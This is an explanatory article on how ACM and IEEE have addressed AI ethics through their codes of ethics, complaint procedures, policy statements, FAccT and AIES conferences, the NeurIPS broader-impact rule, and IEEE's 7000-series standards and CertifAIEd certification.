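# ACM and IEEE on AI ethics: codes, policy statements, standards and their influence

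## The two societies and their codes of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) are the two largest international societies for people who build computing systems. ACM, founded in 1947, deals only with computing. It has over 100,000 members, publishes 60 journals and helps to organise 170 conferences, according to its magazine, Communications of the ACM (2023). IEEE has predecessors dating back to 1884. Its members include physicists, software developers and medical doctors as well as electrical engineers, so it now uses its full name only on legal documents.

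Two parts of IEEE matter for the ethics of AI. The IEEE Computer Society (IEEE-CS) serves computing professionals and claims about 375,000 "community members" in 168 countries, a term that may include people who don't pay dues. The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) develops and publishes technical standards, including those for Wi-Fi. Wolf and Flick (2024), in *On the Ethics of Misapplying a Code of Ethics*, estimate that ACM and IEEE-CS together represent no more than half a million computing professionals worldwide.

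The societies have used three kinds of instrument, which differ in whom they bind. A code of ethics states the duties of individual professionals and normally binds only the society's members. A technical standard sets out requirements or a process that an organisation may adopt and claim to follow. The society approves it by a formal vote, but its use is voluntary unless a law or customer requires it. Certification is an assessor's finding that a product, organisation or person meets published criteria. ACM has relied mainly on its code, along with policy statements and research conferences. IEEE also has a code, but it put more of its AI work into a long design document, *Ethically Aligned Design*, and the standards and certification scheme that followed. The codes came first, and the two societies wrote one of them together.

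### The joint Software Engineering Code

In May 1993 the governing board of IEEE-CS set up a steering committee on establishing software engineering as a profession. The ACM Council endorsed a similar commission the same year, and by January 1994 the societies had a joint committee. *Software Engineering Code of Ethics* (Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson, 1997) reports that the committee's members wanted standards of practice on which employers, certifiers and universities could base their decisions. They recommended standard definitions, an agreed body of knowledge, ethical standards and curricula, and created task forces to do the work.

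Donald Gotterbarn, a computer scientist at East Tennessee State University, chaired the task force on ethics. Its members drafted the code by e-mail over about four years. They studied existing codes in computing and engineering, including those of ACM, IEEE, the British Computer Society and the US National Society of Professional Engineers. In November 1997 they published version 3 and asked practitioners for comments.

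*Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved*, the announcement in Communications of the ACM, explains that the drafters reordered the principles in the final text, version 5.2, to match the order in which professionals should consider their obligations. The public now comes first, rather than the product as in version 3. The drafters also added a short version at the front, a clause against prejudice, and language treating maintenance the same as new development. Their advice on reporting became more cautious. Version 3 required engineers to report anything they reasonably believed to be a violation. Under version 5.2, they first raise the matter with the people involved, and go to the authorities when that is impossible, counter-productive or dangerous.

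The societies adopted the code in 1998, though some sources give later dates. 1999 is the year on the societies' joint copyright notice. 2000 comes from the abstract of a reprint, *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* (Gotterbarn, Miller and colleagues, 2001), and looks like a slip, since the same article carries the 1999 notice. An IEEE Computer Society press release (2016) describes the code as "recently approved", about 17 years after its adoption.

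The eight principles cover the engineer's duties to the public, to clients and employers, to the profession and to colleagues, as well as the product, independent judgment, good management and the engineer's own continuing education. The public interest takes priority. Engineers owe an employer their best efforts only so far as that is consistent with the public interest, and the preamble makes concern for public health, safety and welfare "primary" in every judgment. The code includes tests for hard cases, such as how a reasonably well-informed public would view a decision and how it would affect the least empowered. It also warns against treating the code as an algorithm that produces ethical answers.

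Consider how it would apply to a present-day case. An engineer asks an AI coding tool for a new payments module, sees the automated tests pass, and ships the module without reading it. Nothing in the code mentions AI, but several clauses in the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, where the full text appears, bear on what the engineer did:

- Under clause 1.01 engineers accept full responsibility for their own work. It is hard to see how someone who chose to ship the module could pass that responsibility to the tool.
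- Before approving software, under clause 1.03, engineers need a "well-founded belief" that it is safe and matches its specifications, that it has passed suitable tests, and that it will not harm people's privacy, their quality of life or the environment. Passing the tests is one item on that list, so it cannot stand in for the others.
- Under clause 3.10 engineers must ensure adequate testing, debugging and review.

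The last clause does not specify who or what must do the reviewing, so an engineer could argue that a check by a second AI system is adequate. For a throwaway script that may well be right. For a payments module the engineer would need evidence that the second system catches the errors that matter, and passing tests would not provide it. The duty also continues after release, because clause 6.08 makes engineers responsible for detecting, correcting and reporting errors. Clause 5.11, which forbids managers to ask an engineer to do anything inconsistent with the code, would apply to a manager who had set a deadline that left no time for review.

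The text can handle this case, even though it dates from the 1990s, probably because it is so general. IEEE-CS still publishes it unchanged in 2026, and no revision appears to be under way.

The code's weakness is enforcement. It addresses "anyone claiming to be or aspiring to be a software engineer", a far larger group than the members of either society, but it contains no procedure for hearing complaints and no penalties. Each society disciplines its members under its own code.

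### The ACM Code and the IEEE Code

ACM rewrote its Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct in 2018, the first update since 1992 according to ACM (2018). Gotterbarn again chaired the task force, and the ACM Council adopted the code on 22 June. The code fills about ten pages of a booklet and has 25 principles in four sections, which cover general ethics, professional responsibilities, the duties of leaders, and compliance (ACM, 2018).

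Most of the ACM code is guidance, with one or more paragraphs under each principle on how to apply it. The principle "Avoid harm", for example, would be nearly useless on its own. Its guidance defines harm as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. People responsible for unintended harm must undo or mitigate it as far as possible, while those responsible for harm intentionally built into a system must make sure it is ethically justified. Professionals must also report signs of risk, and whistle-blowing may be necessary if their leaders do nothing. The guidance adds that careless reporting can itself do harm.

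Under principle 2.5 of the ACM code, which covers evaluating systems and their impacts, professionals should take "extraordinary care" to identify and mitigate the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, professionals should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". This is fairly demanding, since a team that releases a model whose behaviour it cannot fully predict and then moves on to the next one has not complied. But the code does not define "frequent" or how reliable a prediction must be, so a team that reviews its model once a year could claim to comply.

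The IEEE code fits on a single sheet. It consists of ten commitments written in the first person ("We, the members of the IEEE"), with no guidance under any of them. The IEEE board voted unanimously to add AI to the code in November 2017, after a volunteer committee had taken a draft through two board meetings and a round of member comments. The change came partly from growing public interest in AI ethics and partly from pressure inside IEEE, where a society on the social implications of technology had long wanted a more effective code.

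The two 2017 additions to the IEEE code most relevant to AI are commitments to "strive to comply with ethical design and sustainable development practices" and to improve the understanding of technologies and their societal implications, "including intelligent systems". The code does not define ethical design. Its only explicit reference to AI concerns people's understanding of intelligent systems, not how to build them, so members who build such systems must rely on the general duties to hold public safety paramount and to disclose dangers promptly.

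IEEE revised the code again in June 2020, producing the current text. Its three articles cover professional integrity, fair treatment of other people, and helping colleagues to uphold the code. It includes commitments to protect privacy, avoid harassment and not retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. To change the code, IEEE must publish a proposal at least three months ahead and let its major boards discuss it. Two-thirds of the directors present must then vote in favour.

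### Complaints and sanctions

Everyone who joins ACM agrees to abide by its Code, and the society publishes its complaints procedure. Under the version in place in August 2022, an individual submits a form identifying the provisions at issue and the facts, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation. It is not quite clear whether non-members may complain. The policy first refers to "individuals" but then to violations by "other Members", which suggests that ACM had complaints between members in mind.

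The chair of ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics looks at a complaint first and has sole discretion to drop it. If the chair takes it up, ACM may offer the accused member a remedy straight away. Otherwise the chief executive, or people they pick, interview those involved, review the documents and recommend whether to go further. The chair then decides, in consultation with the chief executive, whether the member broke the Code. The mildest sanctions are counselling and a letter of admonishment. ACM can also temporarily bar someone from its conferences, publications or volunteer posts, or suspend or expel them.

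If a member rejects the chair's recommendation, the case can go to the ACM Council. The Council considers whether a violation more likely than not occurred, and any sanction requires the agreement of three-quarters of all Council members in a secret ballot. Sometimes the chair instead offers a hearing before three randomly chosen Council members, two of whom must agree. The ACM president hears the final appeal.

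All of these sanctions concern a person's place in ACM. A ban could seriously damage the career of an academic who needs to publish at ACM conferences, but it would matter much less to a company engineer who never attends them. The chair and the chief executive may decline a complaint when another organisation has a more substantial interest in the dispute, or when the dispute is already the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation. Complaints about an employer's unsafe AI product would often meet one of these conditions.

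Few people use the procedure. According to Communications of the ACM, in the years after the 2018 update the society received 5 to 10 complaints a year under the Code, of which 2 to 5 were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. A table in the same article lists 5 to 10 "investigations" a year, but its title refers to complaint submissions, so the figures in the text are better. Ten complaints a year is one for every 10,000 members. ACM's publications board, which deals with plagiarism and similar offences, receives about 100 complaints a year and can act on roughly 35.

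The examples in the article also come from academic life. The table illustrates a Code violation with a conflict of interest at a conference or journal outside ACM. The one expulsion the article describes followed a long investigation into scientific misconduct, which also uncovered a ring of researchers colluding in peer review. Neither example involves a harmful product. ACM keeps most outcomes confidential, so an engineer cannot look up past decisions to see how it interprets parts of the Code, such as the passage on machine learning. In 2023, an ACM committee proposed sharing more about serious cases, against the advice of a law firm that saw a "significant" risk of defamation claims.

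IEEE's code has no complaint procedure or list of sanctions. Its members agree to support colleagues in following it and to strive to ensure that they do, while IEEE takes reports of ethical violations through a separate channel. Wolf and Flick note that ACM states on its application form that members must abide by its Code, but they found no mention of a code on IEEE-CS's landing page or "about" page. They suspect that relatively few computing professionals in IEEE know that its code applies to them.

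### Who falls outside the codes

Wolf and Flick both helped to write ACM's 2018 Code, and Wolf has chaired the committee that handles complaints. Their main point is that both codes bind only individual members. A medical board can end a doctor's career after a patient complains, but computing has no licensing and no such board, so a programmer whom ACM expels can keep writing software.

The codes do not apply to companies. Some critics have asked why the societies do not hold the firms that build the technology to their principles. In response, Wolf and Flick imagine ACM trying to investigate Alphabet because YouTube's recommendations tend to steer viewers towards extreme videos. They ask who would conduct the interviews and whether employees could speak without fear of retribution. ACM could issue a public statement about the harm, but large technology companies help pay for the societies'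 conferences and might retaliate. The societies might also go easier on their sponsors, leaving less generous companies to face more scrutiny.

Wolf and Flick consider two ways to extend the codes. One is to apply them to everyone who publishes in the societies' journals, which would add many academics but few working engineers. The other builds on the corporate memberships that IEEE-CS already offers. A company could join only by committing to high ethical standards, and the society would praise companies whose practices it had verified. Wolf and Flick call this "name and praise" and concede that it has limits too. The scheme would also be much closer to certification than to a code of ethics.

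### Testing whether the ACM Code changes decisions

Even without enforcement, the codes might matter if they change what people decide to do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this in an experiment with 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States. The students received extra course credit, and a survey company recruited the professionals, who all had at least five years of experience.

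The researchers wrote 21 short scenarios, 15 based on ethical questions that developers had posted to an online forum and six adapted from an earlier study of corporate codes. After a trial with nine graduate students, they kept 11, favouring those on which people disagreed, because easy cases can be settled without a code of ethics. The topics included collecting user data, code quality, honesty with customers and taking an employer's data home. One scenario resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen cars ran software that lowered their emissions only during official tests.

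Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers randomly assigned 34 students and 56 professionals to a control group, which read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other 29 students and 49 professionals read that the ACM Code was the backbone, and saw a brief version of it with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to the vignettes in random order, choosing one of two actions or "unsure" for each.

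The researchers compared the two groups on each vignette with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which uses ranks and so does not require normally distributed answers. Running many tests makes it likely that one will look significant by chance, so they applied a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. They found no significant difference on any vignette, for students or for professionals. The result for students was the same after they removed two who had apparently not spent time with the Code.

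The result is evidence that giving developers the Code will not noticeably improve their decisions, but it is weaker evidence that the Code has no effect at all. As McNamara and colleagues acknowledge, the sample was small, the two options were often not the only reasonable ones, and the answers measured intentions instead of behaviour. By a standard calculation, a study with groups of about 50 will usually detect a difference on a two-way choice only if it is around 27 percentage points or more, and the student groups were even smaller. The experiment would probably have missed an effect of five or ten points, which would still be worth having.

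The control group had also just read that their company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the ACM Code with a general appeal to ethics and could not show how either would compare with no reminder. Because participants read the Code only once, the experiment also could not show whether years of teaching, colleagues who cite the Code in a dispute, or a real threat of sanctions would affect decisions. Several studies of codes in other fields found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, and others found no effect.

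In the Dieselgate vignette, the response counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the Code were willing to build the cheating software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. Among the students, 19 mentioned the real Volkswagen scandal when the researchers asked afterwards about news stories. None of those 19 had agreed to build the software, a statistically significant difference from the other students (p = .013). The researchers had not assigned students to know about the scandal, so those who follow the news may already have been more careful. McNamara and colleagues still suggested helping developers see the parallels between their own decisions and well-known software scandals.

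## ACM's policy statements and conferences

ACM's Code binds only ACM members, and most legislators and technology companies have no reason to join. ACM tries to reach them through policy statements. It also runs research conferences, whose organisers can set conditions for publication.

### How a statement comes about

Volunteer experts write the statements. ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), a press release, describes the process for a set of principles on algorithms. A working group on algorithmic accountability began the project inside the US Public Policy Council (USACM), which handled ACM's dealings with the American government. Drafts started in a committee and went to the full council for approval. USACM issued the principles on 12 January 2017 and a joint version with its European counterpart on 25 May, according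 to *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), a post by ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI).

The US and European committees now work under the ACM Technology Policy Council (TPC), which released their joint statement on algorithmic systems in October 2022. Of the 25 specialists who worked on the statement, two led the writing, eight made important contributions and fifteen commented or helped in other ways.

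ACM's policy statements are not binding. The 2017 press release carries a disclaimer that the council's statements do not necessarily represent the views of ACM, so they don't clearly commit the society itself. The US committee's statements are apolitical only in the sense that they favour no party. ACM's *Key Issues and Resources* calls them "data-driven, apolitical statements", but the 2022 statement asks governments to make audit trails compulsory.

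### What the principles ask for

USACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) sets out seven principles in two pages. It says that people who own, build or use an algorithm should know how it could be biased. Regulators should encourage ways for people harmed by an algorithm to question its decisions and seek redress. Institutions are responsible for their algorithms' decisions, even if they can't explain them in detail, and should try to produce explanations. Builders should describe how they collected their training data. The remaining principles cover record-keeping for audits and tests for discrimination.

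Most of this is about how to check systems, and little of it is about what they should do. The computer scientist Jeanna Matthews explains in *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls* (2020) that the aim was to enable human oversight. Once people can inspect a system, they can compare it with specific ethical standards.

The principle on auditability is typical of the statement's level of detail: "Models, algorithms, data, and decisions should be recorded so that they can be audited" where someone suspects harm. It specifies what to record, but not how long to keep the records or who may see them. Five years later, *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) made managers responsible for this record-keeping. It added that auditors should be able to replicate results, and that organisations should publish their auditing strategies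 so outsiders can suggest improvements. It still set no retention period or file format. Such details belong in technical standards, such as those IEEE has developed on transparency and bias.

The first of the 2022 statement's nine principles is its biggest addition. Under it, designers need expertise in the area where people will use a system, a scientific basis for that use, and legitimacy in the eyes of those it affects, all before they build the system. The statement comes closest to a ban in a footnote, which says that nobody should therefore deploy projects with no clear scientific basis, such as software that infers personality traits from photographs of faces. Other new principles concern security and privacy, maintenance over a system's lifetime, and carbon emissions.

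In 2017, USACM accepted that privacy, trade secrets or the risk of people gaming a system could justify showing data only to qualified people. Baeza-Yates and Matthews kept that exception but ruled out using it to limit third-party scrutiny. They also urged developers to remove terms of service that discourage researchers from publishing test results.

The statement recommends stricter transparency for systems with more impact, such as those used in hiring or credit. It also warns against simply maximising accuracy, since missing an illness in health care can be much worse than a false alarm, while a false positive in criminal justice may put an innocent person in prison. The statement leaves these choices to professionals, in consultation with the people affected, and leaves liability to the law. It calls its principles "inspirational", but also says market forces are unlikely to make companies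 weigh these risks properly.

In the summer of 2023 the TPC published eight principles on generative AI. Four of them adapt earlier ones on transparency, auditing, the environment, and security and privacy. The other four are new:

- **Limits on deployment:** governments should apply or revise the law to restrict generative AI where necessary to minimise harm. High-risk systems need safeguards that include human oversight.
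- **Ownership:** intellectual property law does not yet deal adequately with how these systems work.
- **Personal control:** people should be able to opt out of having their data used for training.
- **Correctability:** providers should keep public repositories where people can report a system's errors.

The opt-out and the error repository are more concrete than most of what came before, because anyone can check whether a company offers them.

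The TPC also publishes TechBriefs, short briefings that each cover one technology. Subjects in 2025 and 2026 include AI agents and AI-assisted coding. A TechBrief explains the technology and identifies gaps in knowledge, safeguards or rules, so a legislator who has never used a coding agent would probably get more from it than from a statement of principles. But a TechBrief doesn't set out what people ought to do, as a statement of principles does, so companies can't comply with it and outsiders can't hold them to it.

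ACM also sends its principles to public bodies. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on its planned AI risk framework, ACM's US committee urged it to consider the Code and attached the 2017 statement. A copy of that statement also appears among 2022 committee testimony in Maryland's legislature. Neither the comments to NIST nor the Maryland testimony shows that an official changed a rule because of the principles.

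### FAccT and AIES

ACM has more direct power over researchers. Its Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) grew out of workshops that began in 2014 at machine learning conferences, and it became a separate conference in 2018. It accepts work from computer science, law, philosophy and the social sciences.

The ninth FAccT conference took place in Montréal in June 2026. Its organisers received a record 985 papers, up from 812 the year before, and accepted 325, or 33%, according to FAccT (2026). Evaluation was the main focus of 115 of them, compared with 30 each for law and policy and for normative questions. Reviewers accepted 109 papers outright and sent back another 304 for revision. They later accepted 216 of those, so about two-thirds of the accepted papers had been revised first.

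The organisers can also use this power to enforce ethical rules. FAccT's guide for authors (2026), updated in August, makes the ACM Code the basis for judging the ethics of every submission, including those from authors outside ACM. Organisers can reject a paper without review for violating the Code, and they consider its ethical soundness just as they do its methods. Wolf and Flick suggested extending the societies' codes to everyone who publishes with them, and FAccT already comes close to doing this. The sanction is mild, since a rejected author can submit elsewhere, but the rules apply to nearly a thousand papers a year, far more than the number of cases ACM's complaints procedure covers.

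ACM's other main conference on the subject is the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which it holds with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The ninth AIES met in Malmö, Sweden, from 12 to 14 October 2026. Its program chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy. The proceedings (AAAI, 2026) include papers on AI agents flooding government services, racial steering in housing searches, and AI summaries that distort people's memories. AIES is only partly an ACM conference, since AAAI publishes the papers and owns the copyright.

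### The dispute over company money

FAccT receives some of its funding from companies whose products its contributors study. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares technology companies with the tobacco industry, found that Google sponsored the conference in all of its first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook in two each.

In March 2021 FAccT suspended Google as a sponsor. Google had just fired Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its Ethical AI team, three months after firing her co-lead, Timnit Gebru. The firings followed disputes, including one over a paper on the risks of large language models. VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* reports that FAccT accepted the same paper for publication that week. This is decent evidence that sponsors could not simply block criticism, but DeepMind, another Google company, remained a sponsor.

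The same oddity occurred again in 2022, when FAccT's steering committee voted to reject sponsorship from Google and Meta but the conference took $75,000 from DeepMind. In an internal review, *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) conceded that the committee might only ever reject companies in recent public controversies, even if other companies had much in common with them. They opposed detailed criteria, which they thought would invite legalistic disputes and make acceptance look like an endorsement.

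According to their review, sponsors gave FAccT $365,000 in 2022, nearly half of the conference's costs, and 71% of that money came from companies. Registration fees brought in only $187,000. Barocas and Hildebrandt put the essential costs at $386,500, but the items they list add up to $336,500. Fees therefore fell short of the essential costs by almost $200,000 using their total, or about $150,000 using the sum of the items, and left nothing for the $190,000 that FAccT spent on travel support and accessibility grants.

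The steering committee, which voted on sponsors, had 72 members. Eighteen had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference, including seven with ties to Microsoft. Barocas, who worked at Microsoft Research, acknowledged that he had a conflict of interest.

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argues that the problem goes deeper than sponsorship. Its main example is a 2021 FAccT paper that audited hiring software from the company Pymetrics. Pymetrics funded the academic team and agreed the audit criteria with them, and four of the paper's eight authors were its employees, including the chief executive. In return, the researchers could examine source code that outsiders normally never see. Young and colleagues argue that by accepting the paper, FAccT certified research with a conflict of interest, and that such arrangements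 crowd out people harmed by algorithms.

Critics of corporate sponsorship draw their strongest evidence from medicine, where reviews have repeatedly linked company funding to favourable results. Nobody has shown the same for FAccT. The medical findings are a good reason to look for an effect there, but a poor basis for estimating its size. Laufer and colleagues' *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) found that industry influence was a major theme in an anonymous survey of 60 participants, but the survey measured concern about influence and did not test for bias. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that there is still little research on company sponsorship across academic conferences.

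FAccT has adopted some of the review's recommendations. Its *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* states that accepting money does not imply endorsement and that sponsors have no say over papers or speakers. The organisers share the budget at a meeting and on the conference's Slack, although the reviewers wanted it online for everyone. New sponsors used to face an automatic vote, but now a vote takes place only if at least two committee members object. The policy contains no version of the proposed 20% cap on any one sponsor's share.

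### From an ACM proposal to a NeurIPS rule

One idea from ACM did become a rule, though at a conference that ACM does not run. In March 2018 the Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger researchers and practitioners within ACM, proposed a change to peer review. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) later reissued the text in *It's Time to Do Something*. They complained that computer scientists routinely advertise the benefits of their work and ignore the harms, which they compared to doctors writing about treatments without mentioning side effects. They therefore wanted reviewers to require every paper to discuss its reasonable broader impacts, positive and negative, with evidence.

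Hecht and his colleagues would still have allowed the publication of papers that did more harm than good, provided their authors were open about it. They wanted universities to consider such choices when hiring and promoting people. They also predicted that some authors would write boilerplate, which they thought better than silence. In an interview for Nature, Gibney (2018) accurately described the proposal as disclosure "or risk rejection", but that phrase can suggest that Hecht wanted to suppress harmful research.

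In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a similar requirement that every paper include a statement on its broader impact, both positive and negative. The conference went further than Hecht's group in one respect, because its call for papers allowed reviewers to reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality.

In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted by NeurIPS. The average length was 169 words. Some authors wrote only "Not applicable", while the paper introducing OpenAI's GPT-3 had a statement of 4,337 words. About 10% of all papers effectively opted out, as did 25% of theory papers, whose authors had been told by NeurIPS that they could. On average, a statement had 4.6 words for positive effects and 3.6 for negative ones.

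So most authors complied, but few can have supplied the well-supported discussion that Hecht's group wanted. Word counts are also a crude measure of thought, and they can't show whether anyone dropped or redesigned a project because of the requirement, as the proposal intended.

The compulsory section lasted one year. In 2021 the program chairs replaced it with a checklist that asked whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*). Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, the checklist is still compulsory but a "broader impacts" section is not. Any discussion of harms in the paper counts towards the page limit, which leaves authors less space for results. NeurIPS can also reject papers or revoke their publication under its code of ethics, and it refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons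 more lethal.

The idea spread to other conferences. ICML, another large machine learning conference, introduced impact statements (Jessica, 2024, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*). ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for conferences on language processing, took much of its checklist from NeurIPS. Since 2025, the EMNLP conference has published authors' completed checklists with their papers. FAccT, ACM's own conference, only encourages authors to discuss adverse impacts.

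Hecht and his colleagues clearly helped to shape the 2020 rule, though NeurIPS might have adopted something like it without them. The best evidence of their influence is the advice NeurIPS gave authors that year, quoted on Andrew Gelman's blog, which referred them to the white paper and a blog post by Hecht's group for motivation and guidance. Hecht also spoke on a panel about ethics in peer review at that year's conference. But NeurIPS also recommended a post from the Centre for the Governance of AI in the same advice, and the US National Science Foundation already required a "Broader Impacts" section in grant proposals, as Hecht's group pointed out. ACM played a smaller part by bringing the group together and lending it a name. NeurIPS itself decided to impose the rule and later to weaken it.

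## IEEE's path from principles to standards and certificates

IEEE also began with principles, then tried to turn them into procedures that a company can follow and an outsider can check. In April 2016 it launched the Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, whose volunteers wrote *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD). Drafts came out in 2016 and 2017, and the first edition in 2019. IEEE's follow-up, *Ethically Aligned Design for Business*, describes the community behind it as academics, data scientists, engineers and tech entrepreneurs.

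EAD has eleven chapters, on subjects from classical ethics to law. NorwAI's *IEEE standards on AI* lists its eight general principles as human rights, well-being, data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. A developer couldn't tell from a principle such as "well-being" what to build. The chapter on methods is a little more specific. It recommends that organisations carry out "a planned and controlled set of activities" to take account of everyone with a stake in a system, but leaves open what the activities should be.

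IEEE meant its standards to fill that gap, and started on them before the book was finished. Work on IEEE 7000, which covers ethics in system design, began in 2016. The project on algorithmic bias, P7003, started in conjunction with the release of EAD, according to *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, a notice from Horizon, the British research institute where the project's chair had worked.

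### How IEEE makes a standard

A project begins when the IEEE SA Standards Board approves a project authorisation request (PAR), which defines the project's scope. A working group of unpaid volunteers then writes a draft. A ballot group votes on the draft, and the Standards Board decides whether to approve the result.

Experts can join a working group freely, but to vote in a ballot they must pay for IEEE SA membership or a fee for that ballot, according to StandICT.eu's *IEEE* entry on the transparency standard. The ballot is still a real check on the drafters. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of IEEE 7000, lists 43 working group members and 77 voters, with only 18 names on both lists.

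P7003 took nearly eight years to go from draft stage to published standard, though Horizon calls it a "7-year journey". AI Standards Hub's *Algorithmic Bias Considerations* dates the draft stage from 17 February 2017, and the draft still had unfinished sections in January 2022. The board approved the standard on 11 December 2024, and IEEE published it on 24 January 2025. The record from IEEE (2025) gives September 2023 as the date of project approval, probably because the board had to authorise the project again.

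### IEEE 7000, step by step

The board approved IEEE 7000 in June 2021. The standard sets out five processes, which a team starts before designing anything. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains how the processes fit together. Both writers belonged to the working group, and Spiekermann was its vice-chair.

The team first describes how and where the system will operate and whom it will affect. A "Value Lead", who knows both ethics and engineering, guides the work but does not take sole charge of the ethics.

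Next, the team and representatives of the people affected look for the values at stake. They answer three questions, each from a tradition in moral philosophy:

- What would be the good and bad effects if people used the system at scale? (utilitarianism)
- How would it change the character of the people affected in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which of the team's own principles does it touch that they would want society to keep? (duty ethics)

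If the local culture has an ethical tradition of its own, the standard encourages a fourth question from that tradition.

The team sorts the answers into core values, such as privacy, and the "value qualities" that support or undermine them, such as informed consent. People usually leave out some important qualities, so the team adds these from law and philosophy. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. They consider, among other things, whether the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether the organisation's leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking. They must also consider existing ethical guidelines.

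In the third process, the team turns each pair of value and quality into a testable "ethical value requirement". For informed consent, the requirement might be that a layperson can find and understand the information instantly. Some requirements don't involve software. For example, if a shop's app lets customers call for help, the shop has to employ enough staff to respond.

The fourth process is risk-based design. For each requirement, the team asks what could stop the system from meeting it (a threat) and designs a control against that threat. For high-risk systems, it also estimates each threat's likelihood and damage and records any remaining risk. The fifth process, transparency management, covers what the organisation tells users and others about this work. Throughout the processes, a Value Register links each value to its requirements, threats and controls by number, so an outsider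 can trace a design feature back to the reason for it.

IEEE 7000 is much more definite than EAD, but it covers little beyond development. *AI Watch*, a review for the European Commission (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), found that the standard needed fuller coverage of deployment and monitoring. The standard also gives no specific guidance on how to design a fair algorithm.

### Transparency and bias

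IEEE 7001 covers transparency, which it defines as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that means something to the person receiving it. By this definition, a company that publishes its source code hasn't made a robot transparent to the patient it looks after. The drafters therefore wrote separate requirements for five groups, which Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe:

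- End users need to understand what a system is doing. A care robot might answer "why did you do that?" and, at a higher level, explain what it would do if its user fell.
- Bystanders and the wider public should be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and at higher levels learn what data it collects about them.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of testing. At higher levels they may need the source code and details of the training data.
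- Accident investigators need a record of events, much like an aircraft's flight recorder.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret all of this, and may also need evidence about how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. An assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has the property required at a given level. Level 1 describes what a well-designed system already offered in 2021, while some higher levels depended on unfinished research. A customer can use the scale to write a specification, and an assessor can use it to grade an existing system. The grades may be less objective than they look, because the late draft that Soler Garrido and colleagues reviewed relied on words such as "detailed" and "appropriate", which two assessors could easily interpret differently.

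IEEE 7003 centres on a "Bias Profile", a record of how the team has dealt with bias. The standard includes criteria for choosing validation data, guidelines on stating the limits within which an algorithm is valid, and advice on preventing users from misreading its output. The 2022 draft also required teams to identify the groups at risk, look for data that stands in for a protected characteristic, justify their measures of bias, and watch for changes after release. Soler Garrido and colleagues wanted more guidance on choosing measures and thresholds, and on telling justified from unjustified bias.

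The standard's aim became more modest during its development. Under the original scope, it would help users certify how they had worked to "address and eliminate" negative bias, but the published abstract refers only to helping them address it. IEEE now also uses the term "productive bias", which makes sense because a hiring system needs to favour qualified applicants.

The table shows the standards discussed here and a selection of others, drawing partly on IEEE's *PARs Under Development*.

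| Number | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7000-2021 | Ethical concerns in system design | Published |
| 7001-2021 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Published |
| 7003-2024 | Algorithmic bias | Published |
| 7010-2020 | Effects of AI on human well-being | Published |
| 7012-2025 | Machine-readable privacy terms | Published |
| 7014-2024 | Systems that emulate empathy | Published |
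| 7014.1-2026 | Emulated empathy in general-purpose AI | Published |
| P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | In progress |
| P7022 | Generative and agentic AI in business | In progress |
| P7999 | Ethics oversight of AI projects | In progress |

IEEE can withdraw a standard by ballot, and it makes a standard inactive if nobody has revised it within ten years. The oldest standard in the table dates from 2020, so none has reached that limit yet.

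### Certificates

IEEE developed certification criteria separate from its standards. By December 2019 it had criteria for accountability, transparency and bias, and its current scheme, CertifAIEd, adds privacy. While IEEE 7000 prescribes a process, Soler Garrido and colleagues describe the certification criteria as based on outcomes. An assessor can therefore examine a finished product even if its makers never used IEEE 7000.

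IEEE offers CertifAIEd to professionals as well as organisations, and calls it "The Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI". Buyers should check who or what holds the mark, because a professional's certificate is evidence of what that person knows and does not show that the systems they build meet the criteria.

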